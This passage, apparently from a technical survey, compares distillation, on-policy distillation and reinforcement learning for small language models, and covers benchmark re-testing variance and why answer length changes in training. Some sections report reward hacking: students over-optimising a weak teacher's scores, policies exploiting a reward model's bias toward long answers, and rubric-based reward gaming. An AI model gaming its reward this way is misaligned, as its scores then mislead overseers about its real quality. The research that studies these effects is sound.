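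DeepSeek's student improved on both easy and hard questions. It solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 questions at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model. The other student improved mainly on easier questions, as it would have with reinforcement learning. It could no longer solve seven of the 18 hard test questions, compared with two for DeepSeek's student. The other student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, a smaller gain than reinforcement learning produced.

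Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when the teacher provides new knowledge. The amount of data could also explain their results. They used at most four answers to each of 7,500 questions, while DeepSeek's student had learned from more than 25 times as many examples. Either way, as they point out, the comparison between reinforcement learning and distillation from a strong teacher is unequal because only the distilled model gets outside material.

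In a further, more equal comparison, the base model imitated its own correct answers, and its test accuracy rose by less than a point, from 62.6% to 63.4%. When it imitated correct answers from the version trained by reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose to 74.2%, almost the same as that version's 74.8%. Reinforcement learning had thus made a useful change to the small model's answers, which a model of the same size could learn by imitation.

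### Small students and long solutions

Distillation can also run into limits in small models. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer do not consistently benefit from long reasoning written by strong teachers. They trained each student on solutions to the 7,500 training questions of the MATH benchmark, using either long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview or short ones from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. The table gives the students' average scores on five mathematics tests, in percent.

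| Qwen2.5 student (parameters) | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Llama students showed the same reversal between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The size of the teacher also mattered, though less clearly. Students with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one, but students with 3 billion parameters learned slightly more from the larger teacher.

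The comparison is between teaching with long solutions and teaching with short ones, so a low score for long solutions does not mean that the student would have done better with no teaching. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9% when taught with a mixture of one long solution to every four short ones, higher than with either kind alone.

The limit also seems to depend on how much the student already knows and how many examples it gets, and a small student with enough of both can evidently learn long reasoning. Li and colleagues found that long solutions were much less of a disadvantage for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek-AI used a similar model as the base for its smallest student, which learned from 800,000 examples and reached 83.9% on MATH-500 and 28.9% on AIME 2024.

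### Teaching a model on its own answers

*On-policy distillation* differs from ordinary distillation in that the student writes the answers, as in reinforcement learning, while the teacher scores every token. For token $y_t$ in an answer to question $x$, the reward is

$$r_t = \ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer written so far. Suppose the student is equally likely to write A or B next, while the teacher would write A 90% of the time. Writing A then earns ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59, and writing B earns ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The average is −0.51, which is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher at that point. It reaches zero when their probabilities match.

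An answer can therefore teach the student something even when all the answers in its group are wrong. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won. It compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner would rarely reach, and on-policy distillation to having someone grade each of your own moves. On-policy distillation still depends on the student sometimes writing the tokens it needs to learn, so developers usually apply it after ordinary distillation.

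In the Qwen team's results for an 8-billion-parameter model, which Thinking Machines reproduces, on-policy distillation improved the model more than reinforcement learning did, with about a tenth of the compute. After ordinary distillation, the model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

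Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment, in which an 8-billion-parameter student went from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 in about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The teacher also had 8 billion parameters, because it worked slightly better than a 32-billion-parameter one. Developers now use the method for very large models too. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained its flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers.

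### Counting the teacher's training

These savings don't account for the cost of making the teacher. DeepSeek-AI spent 147,000 GPU-hours on R1 after pretraining, including 101,000 to train R1-Zero by reinforcement learning and 5,000 to create data for imitation. The total cost was $294,000 at the rental price DeepSeek-AI assumed.

If the teacher costs $T$, and training one student costs $s$ by distillation and $r$ by reinforcement learning, distillation is cheaper overall when the number of students $n$ satisfies

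$$n > \frac{T}{r - s}.$$

With R1's compute for $T$ and the Qwen team's figures for $r$ and $s$, the threshold is 147,000 / 16,120 ≈ 9.1, so distillation would use less compute in total, including the teacher's, from the tenth student onward. This is only an illustration, since the figures come from different teams and models. A developer who already has a teacher, or would have built one anyway, saves compute from the first student.

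Reusing the teacher's earlier answers may also save some compute. Ordinary distillation discards the answers that the teacher generated during its own reinforcement learning and then generates a new set. The method in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) trains the student on the old answers instead.

### Direct comparisons from 2026

The 2026 comparisons favour training a small model by distillation and then by reinforcement learning. They do not show that distillation is always better when a developer can use only one method. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used the same mathematics questions for both methods, and reinforcement learning gave better results in almost every model they tested. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either method alone, though they tried the combination only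 on models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their main teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, so small models probably had less to learn from it than from R1.

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter teacher. On seven tests of mathematics and science, the student scored 33.6% at best with on-policy distillation and 38.5% with reinforcement learning. The two runs used different sets of questions, so the comparison is loose. The result also depended heavily on preparation. When the researchers first improved the teacher by reinforcement learning and gave the student a short course of ordinary distillation, on-policy distillation ended at 43.8%, compared with 29.2% without these steps.

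The order of training also mattered. After the student had been through reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation from the original teacher lowered its score from 38.5% to 28.4%, even though its token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. Distillation helped when it came before reinforcement learning. Among students with similar scores, those that began with on-policy distillation gained more from later reinforcement learning than those that began with ordinary distillation, and the gap widened with more compute.

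A larger teacher was not reliably better for small students. The 4-billion-parameter student reached 32.7% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher but 29.3% with a 32-billion-parameter one. With the same teacher, smaller students closed a smaller fraction of the gap to the teacher's score.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, covered a wider range of sizes, with students and teachers from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained every teacher with GRPO on school and competition mathematics, then tested all 25 pairings of teacher and student. When teacher and student were the same size, students taught by on-policy distillation scored within half a point of students trained directly by reinforcement learning, at all five sizes.

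Larger students benefited from larger teachers. The 7-billion-parameter student's best score rose from 72.7% with the smallest teacher to 81.9% with the largest. The smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, hardly benefited. It scored 39.8% with reinforcement learning alone, 40.8% with its best teacher, and 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter teacher. On these questions, and with a single run per pairing, a much stronger teacher could not replace reinforcement learning for a model this small.

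Bao and colleagues also found over-optimisation. They treated the teacher's token scores as the proxy reward and test accuracy as the gold reward. Whenever accuracy fell late in training, the teacher's scores kept rising, and the decline was clearest with the smallest teacher. A weak teacher can thus lead to over-optimisation, just as a weak reward model can. Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable" because a student that stays close to the teacher always produces output to which the teacher assigns high probability, but that output can still be wrong.

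Distillation can have a much larger advantage outside mathematics. In *RLiD* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained directly by reinforcement learning took 11 to 14 GPU-hours to reach 80% to 86% success on household tasks in a text-based game. Imitating a trained teacher's successful choices brought it to at least 99.3% on unseen games before any reinforcement learning of its own. But in a box-pushing puzzle, distillation mainly made learning faster. Students reached about 76% success after imitation and 150 rounds of reinforcement learning, compared with about 1,000 rounds without a teacher.

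Much of what these teachers pass on comes from reinforcement learning. In *OPDArena* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student started at 20.2% on mathematics. Learning from an 8-billion-parameter base model raised its score by 0.5 points, while learning from the same model after reinforcement learning raised it by 6.6. Rewarding the student only for following the changes that reinforcement learning had made to the teacher produced a similar gain of 6.9 points.

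## Training runs in which small models improved, and how the gains survive re-testing

Reinforcement learning has raised the scores of many small models, but it doesn't account for all of the improvement in these runs. When a run starts from a distilled model rather than a base model, part of the final score comes from the distillation.

### Ten base models and one simple recipe

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Every model was trained with the same settings on about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems. The table gives average percentage scores on six mathematics tests. The last column, calculated from these scores, shows the share of the original errors that training removed.

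| Base model (parameters) | Before | After | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Math (7 billion) | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 | 36% |
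| DeepSeek-Math (7 billion) | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 | 20% |
| Mistral v0.1 (7 billion) | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 | 13% |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 | 30% |

All ten models improved. Among the general Qwen models, the smallest gained least, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained more points than the 32-billion one. The share of errors removed rises with size, though not at every step. Gains differ at least as much between model families as between sizes. The five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained between 11 and 22 points, a wider range than that of the Qwen models from 1.5 to 32 billion. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that pretraining strongly affects what reinforcement learning can achieve.

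DeepSeek-AI had reported that base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully. The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement, because DeepSeek-AI judged its models by the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and the smallest models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* barely improved on it either. Averaged over 32 attempts at AIME 2024, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 0.3% to 0.7% and the 1.5-billion one from 0.1% to 4.2%, while the 32-billion one went from 4.5% to 27.2%. The 0.5-billion model improved much more on GSM8K, a set of easier school word problems, where it rose from 36.7% to 49.5%.

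The training problems also can't be too hard for the model. Zeng and colleagues sorted theirs into three levels of difficulty and found that training failed when the level did not suit the model.

### Better reasoning or better-presented answers

Some of a base model's gain comes from learning to present its answers properly. Base models follow instructions poorly and often don't stop when they should, and the checker marks an answer wrong if it can't find it. Mistral v0.1 went from 21% to 75% on GSM8K but only from 4% to 16% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The much larger gain on the easier GSM8K problems suggests that the model could already do much of the arithmetic.

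*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math got right after training. Before training, the model had got them wrong when it always chose its most probable next token. When the untrained model instead tried each problem 64 times with random sampling, it was right on 23.5% of attempts and solved all 29 problems at least once. Training had raised the probability of correct answers that the model could already produce. The paper concludes that short training mainly improves formatting, and that longer training can add a modest gain in reasoning.

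Zeng and colleagues found a larger change in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Even when each version had up to 128 attempts per problem, the trained one solved 13 to 30 percentage points more of the problems from the AIME and the AMC, an easier American competition. They take this as evidence that training improved the model's reasoning, rather than only making its existing solutions more frequent. The two results are compatible, since they come from different models and GSM8K leaves little room to show new abilities, and neither supports the view that the gains come entirely from formatting.

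### A search agent with 0.8 billion parameters

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with fewer than 1 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each training question depends on two to four linked facts, so the model often needs information from one passage to choose its next search.

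The reinforcement learning started from a model that the Qwen team had already trained to follow instructions. The team has not documented whether that earlier training involved distillation. The reinforcement learning itself used no teacher model, although earlier work on models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters had found this kind of training too unstable without one.

The test had 51,713 questions from seven collections, six of which were not used in training. The untrained model's answer exactly matched the reference on 9.2% of the questions. After up to 180 training steps, the average exact-match rate was between 27.1% and 30.7%, depending on the reward. The best run reached 35.2% after 310 steps and was still improving when the computing budget ran out.

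The starting score is low even though Jayadas and colleagues first searched for the prompt that suited the untrained model best, which raised its score roughly elevenfold. With the original prompt, the improvement from training would have looked much larger.

They compared three rewards. One paid 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Another gave partial credit for overlapping words, using the F1 score

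$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Ludwig van Beethoven" and the model answers "Beethoven", then $P = 1$, $R = 1/3$ and $F_1 = 0.5$. The remaining reward was the same except that a well-formed answer with no overlap still earned 0.1.

Partial credit matters because GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of answers. Suppose one of five answers is "Beethoven" and the other four are entirely wrong. Under the exact-match reward, all five score 0, so their rewards do not change the model. Under the overlap reward, the scores are 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so "Beethoven" gets an advantage of +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. The model can then learn from a nearly correct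 answer before it writes a correct one.

The exact-match reward produced the lowest score, even though the test measured exact matches. It scored 0.271, compared with 0.305 for overlap and 0.307 for overlap with the 0.1 minimum. Jayadas and colleagues ran each reward with three random seeds, numbers that fix the random choices in a run, and the exact-match reward came last with all three. If the rewards were equally good, the chance of this would be (1/3)³, or about 4%. The chance that any one of the three rewards would come last every time is 11%, so the ranking is only suggestive.

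The exact-match policy's main weakness was that it often failed to give an answer. On questions that needed several facts, 22.8% of its attempts ended without one, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for policies trained with the other two rewards. Among attempts that finished after two searches, it was the most accurate. One exact-match run recovered late, from 0.249 by step 180 to 0.318 by step 310, so the reward may slow learning without lowering the best performance the policy can reach.

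Larger groups might help as much as partial credit, because five answers are more likely than fifty to all earn the same score. The researchers did not test this or record how much rewards varied within groups. They cite a study of models with at least 3 billion parameters in which partial credit for overlap did worse than an exact-match reward because the policy stopped giving answers. In their own experiment, the 0.1 minimum produced the highest training reward with one seed but not the highest rate of exact matches, because it also gave credit for well-formed wrong answers.

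### Distilled models with 1.5 billion parameters

DeepSeek-AI's smallest distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, became a common starting point for low-cost experiments. In February 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues trained it on about 40,000 competition problems to make DeepScaleR-1.5B, which raised its score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%. Training took 3,800 GPU-hours and cost about $4,500.

Most of the compute in such a run goes to generating long answers, so they began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and raised it to 16,000 at step 1,040 and 24,000 at step 1,520. They estimated that directly copying DeepSeek's experiments, with a limit of 32,000 tokens for 8,000 steps, would have taken at least 70,000 GPU-hours. According to *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a model card from the same project, the three stages ended at 33%, 38% and 43%.

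More than half of the first stage's gain, from 22.9% to 33%, only made up for the 8,000-token limit on answers. A copy of the model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview bnb 4bit*, gives a starting score of 22.9% under that limit, about 6 points below the score with longer answers.

Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, tried to do the same for about $42, with four GPUs for 24 hours. Their most successful run on AMC 2023 used 7,000 problems of mixed difficulty, with six answers to each. The score rose from 63% to 80% within 50 to 100 steps, but after 150 to 200 steps it fell and the model began mixing languages in its answers. Another run, which favoured short correct answers, scored 46.7% on AIME 2024, higher than DeepScaleR.

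Dang and Ngo's other results should have raised doubts about gains this large. Two of the three runs scored only 30.0% on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, which has 500 questions, all three ended between 83.8% and 85.4%, compared with about 83% at the start. The large gains were on tests of 30 and 40 questions. Dang and Ngo also reported a checkpoint from step 50 or 100 of each run, before performance declined.

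### How much a score moves without any training

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth about 3.3 percentage points. A score of 46.7% means 14 correct answers, and 30.0% means nine. AMC 2023 has 40 questions, so each is worth 2.5 points.

If a model has the same chance $p$ of solving each of $n$ questions and tries each once, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

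If a model has a probability of $p = 0.3$ of solving each question, the standard deviation of its score between runs is 8.4 percentage points on a 30-question test and 2.0 on a 500-question test. In practice the standard deviation is smaller, because a model solves some questions almost every time and others almost never. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 4.8 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024, or about one and a half questions.

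Choosing the best of several results makes this worse. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a researcher tested ten checkpoints once each and the model had learned nothing, the best checkpoint would still appear to have gained about 7 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and varied one part of the procedure at a time:

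| What changed | Largest reported variation in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is | 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens | 8 points |
| The computers running the test | 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 6 for a 7-billion one |

The choice of testing software usually changed scores by only 1 or 2 points. A low limit on answer length or an unsuitable prompt also lowered scores. Many published comparisons take the baseline from another paper, which may have used different settings, so several of these factors can affect a comparison at once.

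Averaging scores over repeated passes through the test removes only part of the uncertainty. The standard deviation for one pass is 4.8 points, so the standard error is 1.5 points for an average of ten passes and 0.8 for an average of 32. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten passes for small tests. More passes do not make 30 questions more representative of mathematics, so a model that happens to do well on the 2024 questions will keep its advantage.

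### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models on one system, with ten seeds for the AIME and AMC and three for the larger tests. They chose the settings that suited each model. The table compares some of their results with those originally reported.

| Run and test | Originally reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and Ngo, mixed-difficulty run, AMC 2023 | 62.9 → 80.0 | 71.5 → 73.0 |
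| Dang and Ngo, short-answer run, AIME 2024 | 28.8 → 46.7 | 28.7 → 29.7 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2024 | 28.8 → 43.1 | 28.7 → 37.0 |
| DeepScaleR, MATH-500 | 82.8 → 87.8 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 64.6 → 77.9 |
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AIME 2024 | 8.6 → 24.0 | 20.7 → 22.7 |
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH-500 | 29.6 → 59.0 | 3.3 → 12.0 |

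The gains from the $42 runs almost disappeared on re-testing. On AMC 2023, the trained model's score fell by 7 points and the untrained model's rose by nearly 9, so more than half of the lost gain was due to an original baseline score that was too low.

DeepScaleR kept a smaller but real gain. It improved by 8.3 points on AIME 2024, about three times the standard error of the improvement, and by 8 points on AIME 2025, which was newer than its training problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it was the only reinforcement learning run on the distilled model with robust gains across tests. A 7-billion-parameter model from the Light-R1 project, for example, showed no significant gain over its distilled starting point.

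This can be true even though one of their charts shows every recent model's gain within the range of scores that the untrained model produced with different seeds. That range describes single passes through the test, and an average of ten passes is much more precise, so a model can be reliably better even if its average is no higher than the untrained model's highest single-pass score. They may also be slightly too harsh on another model, FastCuRL. They describe its AIME 2025 gain as insignificant and as a sign of overfitting to older tests, but the gain is 4.7 points and their published spreads imply a standard error of about 2 points.

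Gains in base models held up better. Reinforcement learning significantly improved almost all of these models on the larger tests, and the re-tested result for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 was nearly identical to the original. The exception in the table is Qwen2.5-Math on AIME 2024, where the difference from the original result again comes mostly from the baseline. Zeng and colleagues tested the untrained and trained models with the same sampling settings, and better settings for the untrained model more than doubled its score.

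In the last row, both versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored far below their original results in the re-test. Zeng and colleagues had used a simpler prompt for this model because it followed instructions poorly, and the re-test probably used a prompt that did not suit it. A standard procedure can therefore underrate small models in particular.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on Qwen base models usually did no better than the Qwen team's own instruction-tuned versions, and concluded that instruction tuning remained superior. But according to Dang and Ngo, at least one of those versions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, was itself trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. The comparison therefore shows that academic recipes were weaker than the Qwen team's, not that small models gain little from reinforcement learning.

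### Longer runs on the same small model

The later runs were much longer. In *JustRL* (2025), He, Qu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 4,380 steps, with eight answers to each of 256 questions per step, or about nine million answers in total. That is more than 200 times as many as in the $42 run. They used something close to plain GRPO, in a single stage with one limit of 16,000 tokens. They averaged scores over 32 attempts per question on the six small tests and four on the three larger ones, and tested the earlier models the same way.

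| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.9 | 22.4 | 37.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 40.2 | 28.7 | 44.9 |
| ProRL-V2 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 53.1 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 52.6 | 38.8 | 54.9 |

The gain of 22.7 points on AIME 2024 is about seven questions, far more than random sampling can explain with 32 attempts at each. Overfitting to that test probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the model also improved by 16 points on AIME 2025. Its scores are close to those of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 52.3% and 39.0% in the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The two teams used different settings, but long reinforcement learning appears to have made up for most of a nearly fivefold difference in size on these tests.

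The same recipe raised the average score of another distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, OpenMath-Nemotron, from 56.7% to 64.3%. This model started from a much higher score than the first and gained less. Each run took about 15 days on 32 GPUs.

He and colleagues saw steady improvement for more than 4,000 steps, without the collapse that Dang and Ngo saw after 200 steps. They also tried two common additions to the training method. With a penalty for very long answers, AIME 2024 scores reached 50% instead of 55%, and adding a more lenient answer checker lowered that to 45%. So a plateau in a small model can come from a change meant to improve training.

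ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, trained the same distilled model on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. After 3,000 steps, the model had stopped improving. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training from that point in two ways. With the original 16 answers per question, the mathematics score rose from 61.7% to 62.1% and then stayed level for the rest of the 535 extra steps. With 512 answers per question, the mathematics score reached 63.0% after 191 steps, and the programming score rose from 52.0% to 54.2%.

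They argue that ProRL plateaued because it sampled too few answers per question, not because it hit a fundamental limit. With more answers per question, fewer groups are entirely right or entirely wrong, and the share of samples useful for training rose from 41% to 62%. The improvement shows that the model had not reached its ceiling, but a gain of 1.3 points in mathematics from 174 hours on 64 GPUs is also consistent with the model being near it.

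In a comparison at equal compute, the 512-answer version was better by 0.33 percentage points over more than 10,000 individual results. The probability that chance variation between questions would produce such a difference is less than one in a million, so the gain is reliable, though small.

### Repeated tests and repeated training

Longer training and more samples address much of the criticism in *A Sober Look*. Gains of 15 points on an average of nine tests are hard to attribute to seeds, decoding settings or hardware, especially when one team tests all the models together. He and colleagues, a competing team, also partly re-tested DeepScaleR and ProRL-V2, and both kept substantial gains. Some sensitivity remains, as their own training curve for AIME 2024 reached 58%, compared with 52.6% in their final table.

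Each model comes from a single training run. Testing one model 32 times shows how good that model is, but not whether another run of the recipe would produce an equally good one. The average gap between JustRL and ProRL-V2 is less than 2 points, which is too small to rank the recipes on this evidence.

Jayadas and colleagues repeated the training, and their exact-match runs scored from 0.249 to 0.301 at the same stage, a large spread for runs that differed only in their seeds. They had no separate data for choosing checkpoints, so each score is the best of about 18 to 31 checkpoints on the test itself, which inflates the results somewhat. That inflation cannot account for a rise from 0.092 to about 0.3 in every run.

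Scores may vary more between training runs in small models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three repeats of reinforcement learning on programming problems. The standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 at 32 billion. Two sizes and three repeats are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that single runs are least reliable for small models, which is where researchers use them most.

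### The runs that nobody publishes

Researchers are more likely to publish a successful run than a failed one, so the published successes show what is possible for a small model and not what is typical.

*L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) reports an exception, a small model that did not improve. Li built the 135-million-parameter model on a single GPU and trained it with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. It solved 24 of the 1,319 test problems before this training, 21 after one run, and 16 after another run with longer answers. The drop from 24 to 16 is small enough to be chance, but there was clearly no improvement. Li suspects that the model solved problems too rarely to learn from the reward, and suggests starting with easier tasks or a teacher's solutions.

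The *SimpleRL-Zoo* experiment is less exposed to this bias than most because it reports all ten models trained under one recipe, including those that improved little. But Zeng and colleagues settled on that recipe after finding that other rewards and difficulty levels of problems made training fail. An estimate of how often reinforcement learning works on small models would have to count those failed attempts too.

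## Why responses get longer or shorter during training

Researchers usually plot the average length of a policy's answers next to its reward, and they have interpreted a rise in both in opposite ways. With a learned reward, they took it as a warning that the policy was exploiting a bias toward long answers. After DeepSeek-R1-Zero, many researchers took it as a sign that the policy was learning to reason.

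DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero in the 10,400-step run described earlier, without first having it imitate worked solutions. Its answers grew to thousands of tokens as its accuracy rose. DeepSeek-AI described this growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications" (quoted in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) and linked it to solving harder problems. But researchers working with human preferences already knew that answers can get longer for much worse reasons.

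### Length under a learned reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in a learned reward came from response length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack contains votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD contains machine-generated comparisons of dialogue.

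To measure the gain at equal length, they sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide, compared the average reward within each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Suppose short answers earn 0 and long ones earn 1 before training, and that training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80% while adding 0.1 to the reward in each band. The average reward rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. The gain at equal length is 0.1, or 14% of that increase.

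The win rates in the table are against the policy before reinforcement learning, with OpenAI models standing in for human judges.

| Preference data | Average tokens, before → after | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

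The 2% figure for WebGPT is unreliable because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, and the figure rose to 15%. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. It mattered less on Stack, probably because those answers were already near the length limit.

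The last column comes from policies trained without a reward model. Their reward was highest at a target length, such as 156 tokens, and fell off on either side. They won about as often as policies trained on the learned reward. A preference for longer answers among the judges could explain only part of this, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT policy gave longer answers than the length-only training did (141 tokens versus 118) but won only 48% of the time.

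The bias toward longer answers came mainly from the reward models. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that the better answer was no more likely to be the longer one, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing and suggests it had learned little besides length.

More recent results show that training with a learned reward can also shorten answers. In *Where and What to Reward* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 668 tokens per answer on open-ended requests. Training it with a reward model lowered the average to 400 tokens when the training prompts were mathematics and raised it to 729 when they were chat. On MATH-500, the length stayed close to the base model's in every run.

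Rubrics can also favour longer answers. In the medical training runs described earlier, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relation to whether answers met the criteria that require something to be absent. Longer answers also make more claims that may be false. The analysis is correlational, so it does not establish that the rubric caused the growth.

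### Why answers often shrink first

When a program checks only the final answer, length does not directly affect the reward, so changes in length must come from what the policy was writing before training or from details of the training method.

In January 2025, before their study of ten models, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset for SimpleRL. The base model tended to mix program code with prose, which made its answers long. Training quickly discouraged this, so the average length fell, then began to rise steadily. A base model that doesn't mix code with prose might not show the initial drop.

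Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, traced a similar drop to a reward for formatting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The scoring program gave 0 for an answer it could not read, 0.1 for a readable but wrong answer, and 1 for a correct one. Until step 88, the model mainly learned to stop before the length limit and to put its answer in the required place, so long, unreadable responses became rarer and the average length fell sharply.

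GRPO's formula helps explain why formatting came first. If all four answers in a group are wrong, but two are readable and earn 0.1 while the others earn 0, dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages of +1 and −1. Formatting therefore has a strong effect while no answer is correct. Once one answer is correct, training mostly reinforces correctness. With rewards of 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, for example, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.72, while the readable wrong one has −0.42, not much better than the −0.65 of the unreadable ones.

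This early phase can account for most of a run's improvement. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that roughly the first 15 steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly removed redundant text and brought over 85% of the total gain. During those steps, a reward that checked only an answer's format worked as well as one that checked its correctness. The format reward then stopped helping. The model's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 36.6% to 51.6% with the format reward and to 53.0% with the correctness reward.

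In the correctness run, answers got shorter for most of training while accuracy rose by 16 points. This is the opposite of the R1-Zero pattern, in which answers got longer as accuracy rose.

Formatting matters much more in some models than in others. In the final scores Xin and colleagues report, the format reward produced 87% of the correctness reward's gain in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math and 77% in the 72-billion-parameter version. Among other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share was 44% for a Mistral model, 59% for a Llama model and about 100% for DeepSeek-Math. Each score comes from one attempt per question, so small differences mean little, but a range from 44% to about 100% is too wide to be noise. The share also has no obvious connection with model size.

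### Answers that hit the length limit

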